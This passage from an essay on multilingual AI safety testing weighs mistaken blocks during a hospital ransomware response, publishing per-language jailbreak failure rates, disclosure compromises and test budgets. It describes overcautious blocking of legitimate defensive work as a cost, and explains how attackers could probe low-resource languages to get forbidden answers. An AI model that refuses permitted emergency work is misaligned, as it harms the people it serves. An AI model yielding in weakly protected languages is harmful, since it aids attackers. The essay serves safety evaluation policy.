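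Even a low rate of mistaken blocks can matter during an emergency. Suppose the hospital's staff send 40 requests while dealing with an attack. The chance of at least one mistaken block is about 4% if the false-positive rate is 0.1%, and about 33% if it is 1%. A mistaken block could cause a harmful delay. Anthropic says that a US state government team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days, though Business Today notes that nobody has independently verified this. Security tests in Vietnamese should therefore include plenty of ordinary defensive work as well as attacks.

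### Should developers publish results by language?

The Frontier Model Forum wants results reported by language and sensitive test items kept private. It does not settle whether the public should see each language's failure rate or only developers and trusted partners should.

Publishing results for each language lets outside researchers check a claim about Khmer, which they can't do from an average over seven languages. It also puts pressure on developers, who may put off repairing a weakness that nobody else knows about. Speakers of Khmer benefit too, because they can learn how well a product's protections work for them. For example, a parent deciding whether a teenager should use a chat assistant needs to know whether it handles messages about self-harm safely in the language the teenager uses.

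The main argument against publishing is that a table of failure rates by language would show attackers where to start. Defenders of publication can reply that attackers could find the weak languages themselves, and that researchers such as Zhang and colleagues already publish results by language for commercial models. But an attacker who tried ten forbidden requests in each of 20 languages would send 200, which might well get the account closed. With a published table, the same attacker could send just ten in the weakest language.

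The danger of publishing test results by language depends largely on what they measure. Developers could publish general ability scores and over-refusal rates in full, since ability scores are already public for many languages and over-refusal rates mainly show where legitimate users have trouble. Publishing failure rates for hate speech or self-harm carries some risk, but attackers gain little from them and speakers of those languages have a strong interest in seeing them. Failure rates for biological, chemical and advanced cyber requests are the most dangerous to publish, so compromises between full publication and secrecy make the most sense there.

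The developer could share full results privately with government institutes and let them confirm publicly that it has met a standard. Each institute might receive results only for the languages it knows well. This would require the public to trust the institutes, and the developer to trust that no government would exploit a weakness for its own intelligence work.

The developer could delay publishing a weakness until it has been repaired, as software companies often do with security flaws. A fixed deadline would prevent indefinite delay, but users would be exposed if it passed before the repair was ready. Delay also makes results less useful. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 within about three months, so a report published after six months might describe a model that few people still used. The developer should also test the newer model before publishing, because it may have the same weakness.

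The developer could state whether each language's failure rate is below 1%, between 1% and 5%, or above 5%. If only one language is in the highest range, attackers learn almost as much as they would from the exact figure. It would be safer to publish the number of languages in each range without naming them, or a failure rate that no tested language exceeds. Either would show readers how uneven the protection is, but a Khmer speaker, for example, still wouldn't know how well it works in Khmer.

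For the most dangerous subjects, a developer could reasonably publish its method, the number of languages tested and the maximum failure rate, share the details with institutes, and release results by language once it has confirmed that its fixes work. Keeping everything secret would be harder to justify, because outsiders could not tell a developer with sensitive results from one that had never run the tests.

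### Would better English tests do more good?

A developer has a limited budget for safety tests, and there is a serious argument for spending it on English. Tests of dangerous capabilities are still immature even in English. Translating a poorly designed test into 20 languages doesn't improve it, while better threat models, grading rules and classifiers can help in every language. Many attackers will also use English because it is their own language or because the model answers best in it.

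This argument depends on how much improvements in one language carry over to others. Suppose better English tests lead to changes that cut the failure rate by a quarter in every language. In the original example, the highest exposure would fall from 6.8% to 5.1%. Spending the same money on the middling language and cutting its failure rate to 1% would reduce the highest exposure to 4.5%, which is only slightly better. English is therefore a reasonable choice if improvements carry over this well.

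After the model improves in the very low-resource language, the highest exposure is 18%. The general improvement would reduce it to 13.5%. Cutting the failure rate in that language to 5% would reduce its exposure to 3%, leaving the middling language highest at 6.8%. But if the developer spent the money on the middling language instead, the highest exposure would still be 18%. Work in another language can therefore help much more than work in English, or not help at all, depending on which language the developer picks.

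The developer can choose better by running a small test first. One hundred harmful requests in each of 40 languages would produce 4,000 answers, or about 133 hours of reading at two minutes each. Most of the speakers reading them would not need specialist knowledge if they only had to mark whether the model refused, helped or wrote nonsense. A language with an 8% failure rate would produce about eight failures, compared with one in English. Eight failures are far too few to measure the rate precisely, but usually enough to show where a larger test is worth the money. The small test would cost much less than a full uplift trial, so a developer could pay for it without giving up most of its work in English.
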